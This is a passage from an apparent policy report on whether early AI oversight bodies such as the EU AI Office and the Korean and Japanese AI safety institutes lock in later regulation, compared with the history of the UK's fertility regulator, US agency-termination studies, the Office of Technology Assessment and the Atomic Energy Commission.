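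The Office organised the drafting but did not write the text. It appointed independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments registered for the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and revised each after participants commented. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and some civil society groups objected that this gave the companies too much influence.

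The chairs finished the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act and about three weeks before the developers' duties began. The Commission and the member states' board judged it adequate on 1 August. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

That part applies to models that may pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A developer writes a framework for identifying risks and deciding which are acceptable. It tests each model against the framework, usually with help from outside evaluators, then sends the AI Office a report. It also tells the office about serious incidents.

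This code could lock in methods before any formal standard exists. Developers have hired staff and written documents to fit it, and the Office's staff are learning to judge reports in its format. When the standards bodies begin work on general-purpose models, the code will be the obvious first draft, and the companies that signed it will have good reason to oppose a standard built on another approach. The interim period may also last longer than expected. Standards for high-risk AI systems, which another part of the Act covers, came so late that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for those systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

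This effect is limited because the code leaves much of the testing to the current state of the art, so developers can replace a particular test without rewriting the code. The code's legal force is also weak. The recitals to the 2026 amendments state that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance, which is why the European Union removed the Commission's power to make a code generally binding. Companies may also show compliance by other means.

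The code's approach is older than the AI Office, too. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies in 2023 that tied safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 many developers promised to write similar frameworks. If the first European standard has the same structure, that structure may come more from the companies' early policies than from the Office's choices.

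The legislators wrote into the Act that a model counts as posing a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission estimated in 2025 that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies had done so. The measure is crude because a developer can improve a model considerably after its main training run. The Commission can change the number without a new law, but companies can calculate the current measure in advance, which would make it harder to replace with a completely different one.

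### The digital omnibus of 2026

The Commission proposed the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and delay some of its rules. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The timetable was tight because most of the Act's remaining rules were due to apply on 2 August.

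The omnibus gave the Office more AI systems to supervise. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had made the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. The January 2024 decision had already singled out such systems. The Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising them, even if the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

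For these systems the Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices. It can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The inspection powers do not cover the models themselves, for which the Office still relies on the requests and evaluations in the original Act. This may cause problems, because a chatbot's faults often begin in its model.

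Member states limited the new powers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft from the Council, which represents their governments, that placed more restrictions on the Commission. In the final text, national authorities keep responsibility for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure, and in much of policing, finance and justice. The Office must tell the national authority before it inspects a company, and must obtain a judge's approval where national law requires it. It must also reply within four months if a national authority asks it to act.

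This was layering, since the legislators left the Office's definition unchanged. Their stated reasons suggest that the Office's host, DG CONNECT, influenced the result. DG CONNECT also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the recitals cite that existing system as a reason to give the Commission responsibility for AI on the largest platforms. This extension might have seemed less natural if the Office had a different host.

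### A large mandate and a small staff

In May 2024 the Commission expected the AI Office to employ more than 140 people. Two years later it had a little over 125, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The UK institute has over a hundred technical staff but, unlike the Office, no power to compel a company.

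The shortage is consistent with how the Commission founded the Office, using redeployed officials and money from an existing programme. The omnibus tries to correct this. Its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, and a new paragraph in the Act's article on the Office entitles it to adequate resources. But the paragraph applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office still has to compete for money every year. Fines go into the EU's general budget and will not pay for more inspectors, though the Office can recover the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules on AI systems. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), critics were complaining by October about the pace and resources of enforcement.

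The Office has found some expertise outside its staff. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent scientists and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The Commission also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which give the Office information without relying on a developer's goodwill.

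### The evaluation due in 2028

*Article 112* of the Act requires the European Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on how the Office is working, whether it has enough powers, and whether to upgrade it and increase its resources. A wider report, due a year later, must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act, and the Commission must assess that question again by August 2031.

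These dates leave open the option of an agency, which Parliament supported in 2023, but the review process favours the present arrangement. The Commission will write the reports, and it would lose work to an agency. The 2028 evaluation focuses on whether to strengthen the Office and does not expressly cover closing it or moving its work elsewhere. Meanwhile, the omnibus has enlarged the Office two years before its first required evaluation. By 2029 a new agency would have to take over a larger staff, ongoing investigations and working relationships with every major developer.

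### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea announced plans for an AI safety institute around the Seoul summit of May 2024 and opened it on 27 November. The science ministry placed it inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory, and appointed Kim Myung-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University, as its first director. He said the institute would help companies, not regulate them. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research organisations joined a consortium to work with it.

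A parliamentary committee approved the AI Basic Act in the same week, and the National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The Act merged 19 bills and came into force on 22 January 2026, after a president from a rival party had taken office. The institute survived the change of government, though both major parties had supported the law.

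Article 12 provides for the institute. Its tasks include:

- analysing risks and studying safety policy
- developing methods and criteria for evaluating AI
- research on safety technology and standards
- international cooperation
- helping with the safety duties that the Act places on companies

These tasks match what the institute was already doing. The article does not name a host, and it says only that the science minister "may" operate an institute. So although the institute now has a basis in statute, the minister can presumably move it, or even stop running it, without asking the National Assembly to repeal anything. The government may fund the institute, but the Act sets no amount.

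The minister holds the powers over companies, so if the institute finds a serious fault, the ministry decides what to do about it. Developers must assess and reduce risks and report to the ministry if their models exceed a threshold of computing power, which the government set at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Officials can demand documents, inspect a company and order it to correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

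### Japan's law without the institute

In May 2025 the Japanese parliament passed an act to promote AI research and use, but left the country's AI institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Several ministries share in directing the institute's work. The act created a strategy headquarters under the Prime Minister and required the government to adopt a basic plan. Officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but the act contains no penalties.

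The law does not establish the institute or define its tasks. The cabinet's first basic plan, adopted in December 2025, still called for strengthening the institute, so ministers evidently did not need a statute to give it a larger role. A later government could reduce that role just as easily. Unlike the drafters of the American bills, the Japanese legislators did not have to choose which of their institute's existing functions to write into law.

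### Lock-in or common design

The four-question test indicates fairly clearly that path dependence does not explain the EU's original choice. Negotiators rejected real alternatives, including Parliament's independent body, in December 2023, before the Office existed. The Office had not made switching difficult either. When the EU institutions signed the Act in June 2024, the Office had legally existed for less than four months and consisted largely of people who already worked for the Commission. Agence Europe's *European Commission prepares to establish future 'European Artificial Intelligence Office'* described the founding decision as following the provisions of the legislation, which Parliament and the member states were still examining. The Office and the Act are alike because both carried out the same political deal. The Act's reference to the January founding decision must have resulted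 from that decision, but the reference imposed few obligations.

The omnibus is a better test, because by 2026 the Office had two years of experience. Legislators could have left more AI systems to national authorities, but they added to the Office's work instead. The Office already knew the models and their developers, which made this cheaper than building the same knowledge in 27 countries. Increasing returns would predict this choice. But the EU's reason for central supervision had not changed since 2023, and the European Commission's *Recital 162* had already justified it as the best use of expertise at EU level. Many national authorities were also late, and by March 2026 only eight member states had named the single contact point that the Act required. Legislators might have turned to the Commission even if the Office had achieved little.

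South Korea's case is weaker evidence of lock-in because the National Assembly passed its law a month after the institute opened. A month's work would not have made it hard for the ministry to choose another host, such as the public agency for internet security. The same ministry sponsored the institute and would administer the law, which is enough to explain why their tasks match. Japan's institute has no statutory successor to compare with it. Its host has not changed, but the government has not had to decide whether to write that host into law.

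Legislators in both the EU and South Korea gave the new powers to the AI bodies' hosts, the Commission and the Korean science minister, and neither AI body has its own legal personality. To create an independent regulator, a future government would therefore have to take powers away from the Commission or a ministry, which is likely to meet more resistance than reorganising an office of a hundred people.

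## From the Interim Licensing Authority to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

Britain took much longer to regulate fertility medicine by law than the EU or South Korea took to do the same for AI. A voluntary authority licensed clinics and embryo research for six years before a statutory regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), replaced it in 1991. The HFEA has now operated for 35 years, despite two attempts to abolish it.

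### A voluntary authority and the threat of a ban

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Oldham in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on the new techniques. In its report of July 1984, the committee recommended a statutory authority to license both infertility treatment and research on human embryos. Passing a law would take years, and most peers and MPs who spoke about the report that autumn opposed embryo research altogether.

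*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) traces the scientists' response through the archives. In November 1984 an internal memo at the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes public money for medical research, discussed a voluntary licensing scheme. The council would run it with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the specialists' professional body. According to the memo, the social services secretary, Norman Fowler, was worried about calls for a moratorium and apparently wanted the profession to start regulating itself quickly.

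The two bodies founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985. A month earlier the Commons had voted 238 to 66 for a bill by the Ulster Unionist MP Enoch Powell, which would have banned creating or using embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. The bill ran out of time, partly because opponents made long speeches to prevent a final vote. Researchers therefore had a strong reason to show that they could police themselves.

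Ministers had little involvement in the authority. When an MP asked about its first report, a health minister replied only that his department had "noted with interest" the document (Hansard, 1986). The HFEA's own history, *IVF regulation ensuring safe and ethical treatment*, describes the government's responsibility as "delegated" to the interim body. This overstates the government's part, because the authority belonged to its two sponsors and no minister could rename or close it. It was also very cheap, costing £82,000 in the first year and an estimated £79,000 in the second (Hansard, 1986). The MRC paid for it from its existing grant, and the RCOG had agreed to pay a share.

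### Licences without legal force

The chair was Dame Mary Donaldson, who had just been the first woman to serve as Lord Mayor of London. Doctors and scientists sat on the authority with lay members. According to *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, AIM25's description of the authority's archive, a clinic or laboratory applied with specific research proposals, members of the authority normally visited it, and the authority then decided whether to grant a licence.

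The authority issued guidelines for treatment and research in 1985. Researchers had to explain why they could not get the same information from other species, and their work had to be relevant to clinical problems such as infertility, genetic disorders or contraception, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*, a history of research on human development. Doctors were to transfer no more than three embryos to a patient at a time, or four in exceptional cases, because multiple pregnancies are dangerous.

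A clinic without a licence from the Interim Licensing Authority broke no law. Kenneth Clarke, then the health secretary, told the Commons in April 1990 that the existing law left each researcher to judge when to stop an experiment and what its purpose should be (Hansard 1990). The authority relied on its sponsors' influence. The MRC could refuse to fund a laboratory, and few gynaecologists wanted to quarrel with their royal college. Fear of another bill like Powell's probably also encouraged compliance.

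The best-known conflict came in 1987 with Ian Craft, who ran a large private IVF unit at a London hospital and objected to the limit on the number of embryos. The authority withheld its approval but could not stop him treating patients. In October 1989 the opposition MP Harriet Harman asked ministers which clinics had had their licences withdrawn or suspended, so other disputes may have followed. She also asked whether the government would give the authority a statutory basis, and the minister, David Mellor, promised legislation at the earliest opportunity (Hansard, 1989).

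By then the authority had changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority, probably to remind ministers that it expected a law. Peter Braude, one of the scientists who campaigned for embryo research, dates the change to December 1988 in *How Did We Get Here*, a Progress Educational Trust report of a talk. In December 1989 the Lord Chancellor called the change recent, so 1989 is more likely.

### What Parliament changed

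The government consulted again in 1986, and 70 per cent of respondents supported a statutory licensing body like the one Warnock had recommended. A white paper followed in 1987 and a bill in November 1989. Introducing the bill in the Lords, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, called the interim authority fully competent at regulating and monitoring clinics, but said the new authority would "in no sense be a direct descendant" of it because its members, functions and powers would be different (Hansard, 1989). The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law on 1 November that year. The interim authority carried on until the HFEA took over licensing on 1 August 1991.

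| | Voluntary, later Interim, Licensing Authority | HFEA in its early years |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement between the MRC and the RCOG | Act of Parliament |
| Mandate | IVF treatment and embryo research | The same, plus donor insemination, storage of eggs, sperm and embryos, and a register of treatments |
| Members and staff | Doctors, scientists and lay people; a handful of staff | Ministers appoint members, with a lay chair and a lay majority; the HFEA hires its own staff |
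| Rules | Its own guidelines | Detailed rules in the Act, plus a code of practice that goes to the minister and Parliament |
| Clinics | Those that chose to apply | All of them; 157 centres applied for the first licences |
| Money | About £80,000 a year from its sponsors | Licence fees and a government grant |
| Sanctions | Refusing or withdrawing approval | Refusing, suspending or revoking a licence, with criminal penalties for working without one |

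The mandate grew most, expanding to include donor insemination, which was older and simpler than IVF and which the interim authority had not licensed. Parliament also wrote rules on matters that a voluntary body could not settle, such as who counts as the parents of a child born from a donated egg. The Act required written consent from everyone whose eggs or sperm went into an embryo. It normally limited storage to ten years for eggs and sperm and five for embryos. During the bill's passage, the government extended licensing to the roughly 30 hours in which an egg is being fertilised.

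Some MPs wanted ministers to take the licensing decisions themselves. Clarke answered that this would put ministers and the Commons in a permanently difficult position by making them take political sides on scientific questions. The Act therefore created an independent body, but it barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing it and limited them to fewer than half of the other members. The first chair was Colin Campbell, a law professor who ran the University of Nottingham. Inspectors still came from the same small field. In June 2026 a peer who had helped pioneer embryo testing complained that HFEA inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed. He blamed inspectors in private practice who were his rivals. Hansard's *Fertility Treatment Regulation* (2026) records only his side of the story, but a small field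 will always have trouble finding inspectors who are both expert and disinterested.

The new code of practice addressed many of the same subjects as the guidelines, including laboratory standards and the role of local ethics committees. It kept the maximum of three embryos and dropped the exception for a fourth. The HFEA later lowered the normal maximum to two.

The HFEA used its powers quickly. By the summer of 1992 it had refused licences to two clinics and two research projects, and had closed a clinic that used fresh sperm without testing the donors for HIV, according to The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992). Its predecessor had no power to close clinics. Four donor insemination centres that were operating in August 1991 no longer held licences by May 1993, according to Hansard (1993), though some may have given up the work. In 2007 the HFEA obtained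 warrants to search two London clinics run by Mohamed Taranissi, but the High Court later found the warrants unlawful. So six years of licensing by consent did not make the sector's regulator unwilling to confront clinics. However, the HFEA's members and staff were mostly new, and an AI regulator that kept its predecessor's whole staff might behave differently.

The new funding also carried a risk. In 1995 the Conservative MP Bob Spink pointed out that about 70 per cent of the HFEA's income for the following year would come from licence fees, and asked whether this put "the gamekeeper a little too close to the poacher" (Hansard, 1995). The interim authority had depended on sponsors that represented the profession, so Parliament had replaced one link to the regulated clinics with another.

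The resemblance between the two bodies is mostly not evidence of path dependence, because Warnock had recommended statutory licensing of both treatment and research before the voluntary authority existed, and both bodies carried out her plan. The interim authority's main contribution was probably to show that the plan could work. Its five years of visits and annual reports gave ministers practical evidence to cite when they asked Parliament to permit embryo research. The promise of a regulator mattered too. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in fertility clinics, calls the creation of the HFEA crucial to the passage of the Act, because it made research answerable to the public.

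### The 14-day limit

The Warnock committee heard several proposals for how long researchers should be able to keep an embryo alive. The RCOG suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop. The British Medical Association preferred 14, and the MRC wanted to stop when implantation, the embryo's attachment to the womb, would normally be complete. Some people, including three members of the committee, wanted no research at all. The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak appears at about that time. The streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, and after it forms the embryo can no longer split into twins.

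The voluntary authority adopted a 14-day limit in its guidelines, although one of its sponsors had asked for 17. Parliament then wrote the limit into criminal law. Under the Act, no licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. The law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days from the mixing of egg and sperm, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

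Five years of licensed research had not made this outcome certain, and Parliament could have stopped the interim authority's research programme with one vote. The government was neutral on embryo research, and members had a free vote. Clause 11 of the government's bill had two versions, one permitting research under licence and one prohibiting it. The Lords chose to permit research by 234 to 80 and rejected an amendment that would have confined it to embryos left over from infertility treatment. In April 1990 the Commons agreed by 364 to 193, a large change from the vote on Powell's bill.

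Theodosiou and Johnson attribute much of the change to embryo testing, in which doctors remove a cell from an embryo to look for genetic disease before transferring it to the womb. The Warnock committee had thought this unlikely to happen for a considerable time. Powell demanded that scientists prove they were working on genetic disease, and work on the technique accelerated from 1986. A team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancies five days before the Commons vote. In their account, the attempt to ban the research helped to produce the result that saved it. They also cite a 1985 poll in which support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 per cent once people heard that it might help to eliminate genetic diseases. If they are right, the interim body's good record was only one of several reasons MPs trusted a licensing system.

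For about 25 years the limit hardly restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor suggests that it may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". This fits Clarke's remark in 1990 that researchers were quite content with it. The limit began to matter in 2016, when British and American teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped. In 2024 the HFEA itself proposed extending it to 28 days.

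On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, recommended raising the limit on embryo research from 14 days to 30. Researchers could study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, and the start of organ formation. Applicants who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a time limit for their own project, and the HFEA would make it an enforceable condition of the licence. The council consulted members of the public. Supporters include the biologists Norah Fogarty and Robin Lovell-Badge. Smajdor objects that the scientists promising benefits from the change are also the people who stand to gain most from it.

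The 14-day limit easily passes the first part of the four-question test, since other limits were available in 1984. But it became hardly any harder to change before 2016, because no laboratory needed a longer period. Continuing agreement explains why the limit lasted through this period better than lock-in does, and the agreement was easier to maintain because the rule restricted nobody.

Lock-in has become a better explanation since then. Many other countries have copied the limit, and changing it in Britain requires Parliament to amend the Act. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, wants reform but told the Lords in June that legislators might "pile in with restrictions" once a bill was open. Critics of the original bill warned that 14 days would be only the beginning, and an extension would prove them partly right, which gives politicians another reason to delay. Many people still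 object to research on embryos in principle, so legal inertia is not the only reason the rule survives.

### The attempts to abolish the authority

The HFEA has survived two plans to end it as a separate body. A 2007 draft bill would have merged it with the Human Tissue Authority, which oversees the use of human organs and tissue. A committee of both Houses objected, and the government dropped the merger. Instead, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 amended the 1990 Act. Among other changes, it required clinics to consider a child's need for "supportive parenting" rather than the need for a father.

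In July 2010 the new coalition government announced that it would reduce the number of public bodies. It planned to give most of the HFEA's work to the Care Quality Commission, the general inspector of health services in England, and research licensing to a new regulator. Opposition was strongest in the Lords. Lord Harries, a former interim chair of the HFEA, attacked ministers for dealing with every public body in "one long, fierce slash" (Progress Educational Trust, *HFEA's future discussed in House of Lords*, 2010). In February 2011 Baroness Thornton argued that the public had learnt to trust the authority, and that Parliament had spent more than 200 hours on the legislation behind it (Progress Educational Trust, 2011).

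The Public Bodies Act 2011 kept the HFEA but allowed ministers to transfer its functions. When they consulted on a transfer in 2012, most respondents opposed it, largely because they feared that specialist knowledge would be lost in a much bigger organisation. The government dropped the plan in January 2013. Justin McCracken, a former head of the Health Protection Agency, then reviewed the HFEA and the Human Tissue Authority, and advised that they should stay separate but work more closely together and ask less of the organisations they regulate.

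The argument that saved the HFEA was that its staff had spent two decades learning a specialised job, and a successor would have had to learn it again for a modest saving. This is a switching cost of the kind Pierson describes, though it is also a sensible reason to keep a regulator that works. But a critic in Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* thought the HFEA was not fit for purpose, and wanted a national bioethics committee that would advise on new developments without making policy. The peer who complained about his inspection believes that IVF no longer needs a special regulator and that the government should treat it like other medicine.

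Later reviews have changed less than the HFEA would like. In 2023 it asked for new powers, including the power to fine. It can suspend or remove a licence, which may harm the clinic's patients, but it cannot impose a financial penalty first. Over 70 per cent of patients now pay for their own treatment and private equity groups own many clinics, whereas the drafters of the 1990 Act expected the National Health Service to fund most IVF. Parliament has not acted on the proposals, and this drift has left the regulator with sanctions that Parliament designed for a different market.

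### How far the comparison with AI goes

The voluntary years are the part of this history most like AI oversight today. Clinics let outsiders inspect them without a legal duty to do so, much as AI developers do under voluntary agreements with governments, and the science moved faster than the law. But the clinics' cooperation also depended on the threat of a ban, since Powell's bill had won a large majority in the Commons. No proposal to ban advanced AI has come close to that in Britain, so AI developers have less reason to accept a demanding voluntary scheme.

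Location makes a bigger difference. IVF clinics treated British patients in British hospitals, and their doctors needed the good opinion of British colleagues. A defiant doctor like Craft could carry on, but he could not easily move his clinic abroad. The leading AI developers are foreign and can withhold their models from Britain. Parliament did face a milder form of this problem, because scientists warned in 1989 and 1990 that a ban on embryo research would drive researchers abroad.

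Legislators who set numerical thresholds for AI can also learn from the 14-day limit. A limit is easiest to agree on before anyone has reached it. Once it starts to restrict valuable work, the people it restricts will ask for a higher one, and its defenders will regard any change as a broken promise. Legislators could prepare for this by setting a review date in the law.

The embryology case probably understates how much an interim AI body could bind its successor. Warnock's committee designed the permanent regulator before the interim one opened, whereas the UK institute was set up without a comparable plan. Parliament could also replace the interim licensing authority at almost no cost, because it spent only about £80,000 a year (perhaps £300,000 at today's prices) and used guidelines that anyone could copy. The UK institute's budget is about 200 times larger, and its testing record and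 specialists would be much harder to replace.

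## How often agencies are ended, split or rebuilt

Long-lived regulators such as the HFEA leave the fullest records, so a history that relies on them makes public bodies look more durable than they are. The best-known estimates of survival rates differ widely. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that of 175 units in the American executive departments in 1923, 148, or about 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), Lewis studied agencies that the US government created from 1946 onwards and reported that 62 per cent had ended by the close of 1997. His own counts, 251 terminations among 426 agencies, give 59 per cent, as does a later article of his.

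### Why the two figures differ

Most of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's findings comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so he missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as the Federal Radio Commission. The agencies in his 1923 snapshot had already survived their early years. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that many of them carried out core functions of the state, which governments seldom give up. Lewis followed each agency from its creation and included independent agencies as well as those inside departments.

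Estimates also depend on what counts as an end. Kaufman counted an agency as surviving as long as a continuous boundary enclosed its staff, even if its name, department or work had changed. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, so renaming an agency or transferring it whole did not count.

His total therefore mixes very different events. When Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in 1995, most of its work stopped and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The National Biological Service ended the same year, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis found that governments rarely give up a function when they close the agency that performs it. Both men can be right, because American agencies are often closed while their work usually continues elsewhere.

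*Organizational Demography*, a reference article on how public bodies begin and end, uses a still wider definition, treating even a new name as a sign that politicians have ended an agency's previous form. The US center has ended twice by that definition, because the government renamed it in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026, but it has never ended by Lewis's. It might not have entered his data at all, because he left out research institutions and any office too small to be listed in the *United States Government Manual*, so his rates are a better guide to what a codified AI body might face than to the prospects of a unit inside NIST.

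### Whether a statute helps

Kaufman found no difference in survival between agencies with and without a statutory origin, but Lewis found that in any given year an agency created by Congress was about half as likely to end as one created by the executive. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) then modelled how long agencies last. His coefficients imply a median life of about ten years for an agency created by the executive with none of the other protections he measured, and about sixteen years for an otherwise identical agency created by statute.

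He estimated that agencies with a statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive 15 years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive 50 years. The second range looks too high, since his published model cannot produce a gap of more than about 14 points from a statute alone. Some other protections had larger effects. For example, a rule limiting how many board members may belong to one party roughly tripled an agency's expected life.

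Lewis argues that such agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. He had to assume that they stay closer, because nobody has a way to measure policy across hundreds of agencies.

Boin and colleagues tested whether the way an organisation was created affected how long it lasted. They studied 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Those that Congress created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, compared with 8.5 years for the eight that began with an executive or departmental order. When the study controlled for other differences, neither type of origin had a statistically significant effect, but the sample is small and the study could have missed a real one. Politicians may also reserve statutes for bodies they already expect to need for a long time, in which case that expected need, rather than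 the statute, would explain part of the difference in lifespan.

The same researchers found that the effect of some protections changes as an organisation ages. An organisation outside any larger department faced a higher risk for about its first five and a half years and a lower one afterwards. This is a reason for caution about the 2024 British plan to turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body, which would have left it without a department to defend it in its early years.

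In *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British arm's-length bodies from 1985 to 2008, counting mergers and replacements as ends. A change of governing party did not make bodies more likely to end, although a British government with a majority can repeal a law far more easily than an American president can. Regulators lasted longer than bodies set up to represent interest groups, and Greasley and Hanretty suggest that ministers hesitate to close a regulator because its reputation would disappear with it. Half of the bodies that ended did so by the age of ten. The study excludes the UK institute because it is a unit inside a department.

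Party mattered much more in the United States. In Lewis's earlier article, an agency's yearly risk rose by about 67 per cent under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created, and roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Both conditions applied to the US center in January 2025. Together, the estimates imply about three times the risk it would have run with a divided government and a president from the party in office at its creation. The center survived, though under two new names.

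Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being closed rises at first and peaks about five years after it starts. They reason that closing an agency is costly and irreversible, so politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be confident. The British and American AI bodies will be five years old in 2028.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

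The Office of Technology Assessment had the kind of protection that the survival studies recommend. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to get advice on technology from outside the executive branch, and put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents over its life. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995. That year a new Republican majority, which had promised to shrink government, gave it $3.6 million to close down.

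Critics said that the office duplicated other agencies, that its reports could take 18 months or more and arrive after the vote, and that it leaned to the left, especially in its doubts about Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, praised its staff but argued that other agencies could do the same work. The House at one point voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee objected that the two organisations worked quite differently, and the final law left the transfer out.

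Congress lost a trained staff, a network of outside experts and a method of reviewing evidence under the supervision of both parties, but it kept the reports and the statute. Reviving the office would require no new law, only money and appointments to its board and advisory council. Yet every attempt has failed. The House voted 248 to 164 against a $2.5 million proposal by Representative Rush Holt, according to io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*. Another proposal failed on the House floor in June 2018, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget included no money for the office.

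Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes the 2019 failure largely to a review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which preferred to strengthen existing agencies. Earlier refusals contributed to this one. Members of the review panel later explained that they had not evaluated a revival, because Congress had shown for two decades that it wanted its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to do this work.

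GAO began technology assessments as a pilot project in 2002 and had published 16 by April 2020, far fewer than OTA's 750, although that figure includes many shorter papers. In 2019 it set up a dedicated office with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. Each expansion strengthened the argument that a restored OTA would duplicate GAO's work, an example of increasing returns favouring the substitute. The old suspicion of bias also persisted. In a 2019 hearing reproduced by Rep. Casten's office (2019), the senior Republican on the House science committee repeated the charges of duplication and bias.

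In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million for the OTA, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, has instead drafted a bill that would write the OTA's substitute, GAO's technology office, into law for ten years with $13.4 million a year (NSCEB, *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, 2026). An American AI center with a statute but no secure appropriation would be in much the same position as the OTA before 1995.

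### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has also split an agency that had become too powerful to leave intact. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a wartime army organisation with no statute of its own. After the war, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge instead. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over sites in 19 states, with about 4,000 civilian government employees, 2,000 military staff and 38,000 contractor employees.

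Congress had changed the leadership, but the commission kept the army's system, in which the government owned the laboratories and factories while universities and companies ran them. The army had adopted this system because it needed scientists and industrial firms quickly. The University of California began running Los Alamos in 1943 and is still one of the partners that manage it. Contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Replacing the contractors was expensive because they employed the people with the necessary knowledge. Many scientists also preferred working for a university to joining the civil service, so lock-in is only part of the explanation.

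The commission's conflict of interest came later. The 1946 act gave the government a monopoly on reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own them under licence, and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. One practical reason for giving it both jobs was that, after years of secrecy, hardly anyone outside the commission and its contractors understood reactors well enough to regulate them. The European Union's AI Office similarly both promotes AI and enforces the AI Act.

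The conflict showed within two years. In 1956 the commission issued a construction permit for a reactor near Detroit, although its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, doubted that anyone yet knew enough to be sure it would be safe. The reforms that followed added to the commission's original design without replacing it. Congress responded to the permit in 1957 by giving the committee a statutory basis and requiring public hearings and public reports. In 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran its development programmes, but both sides still answered to the same commissioners.

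By the early 1970s, the layers added to the Atomic Energy Commission were no longer enough. Utilities were ordering reactors faster than regulators could review them. In 1971 a federal court found that the commission had not taken its duties under environmental law seriously. Hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973 showed that some of the commission's specialists doubted its safety rules.

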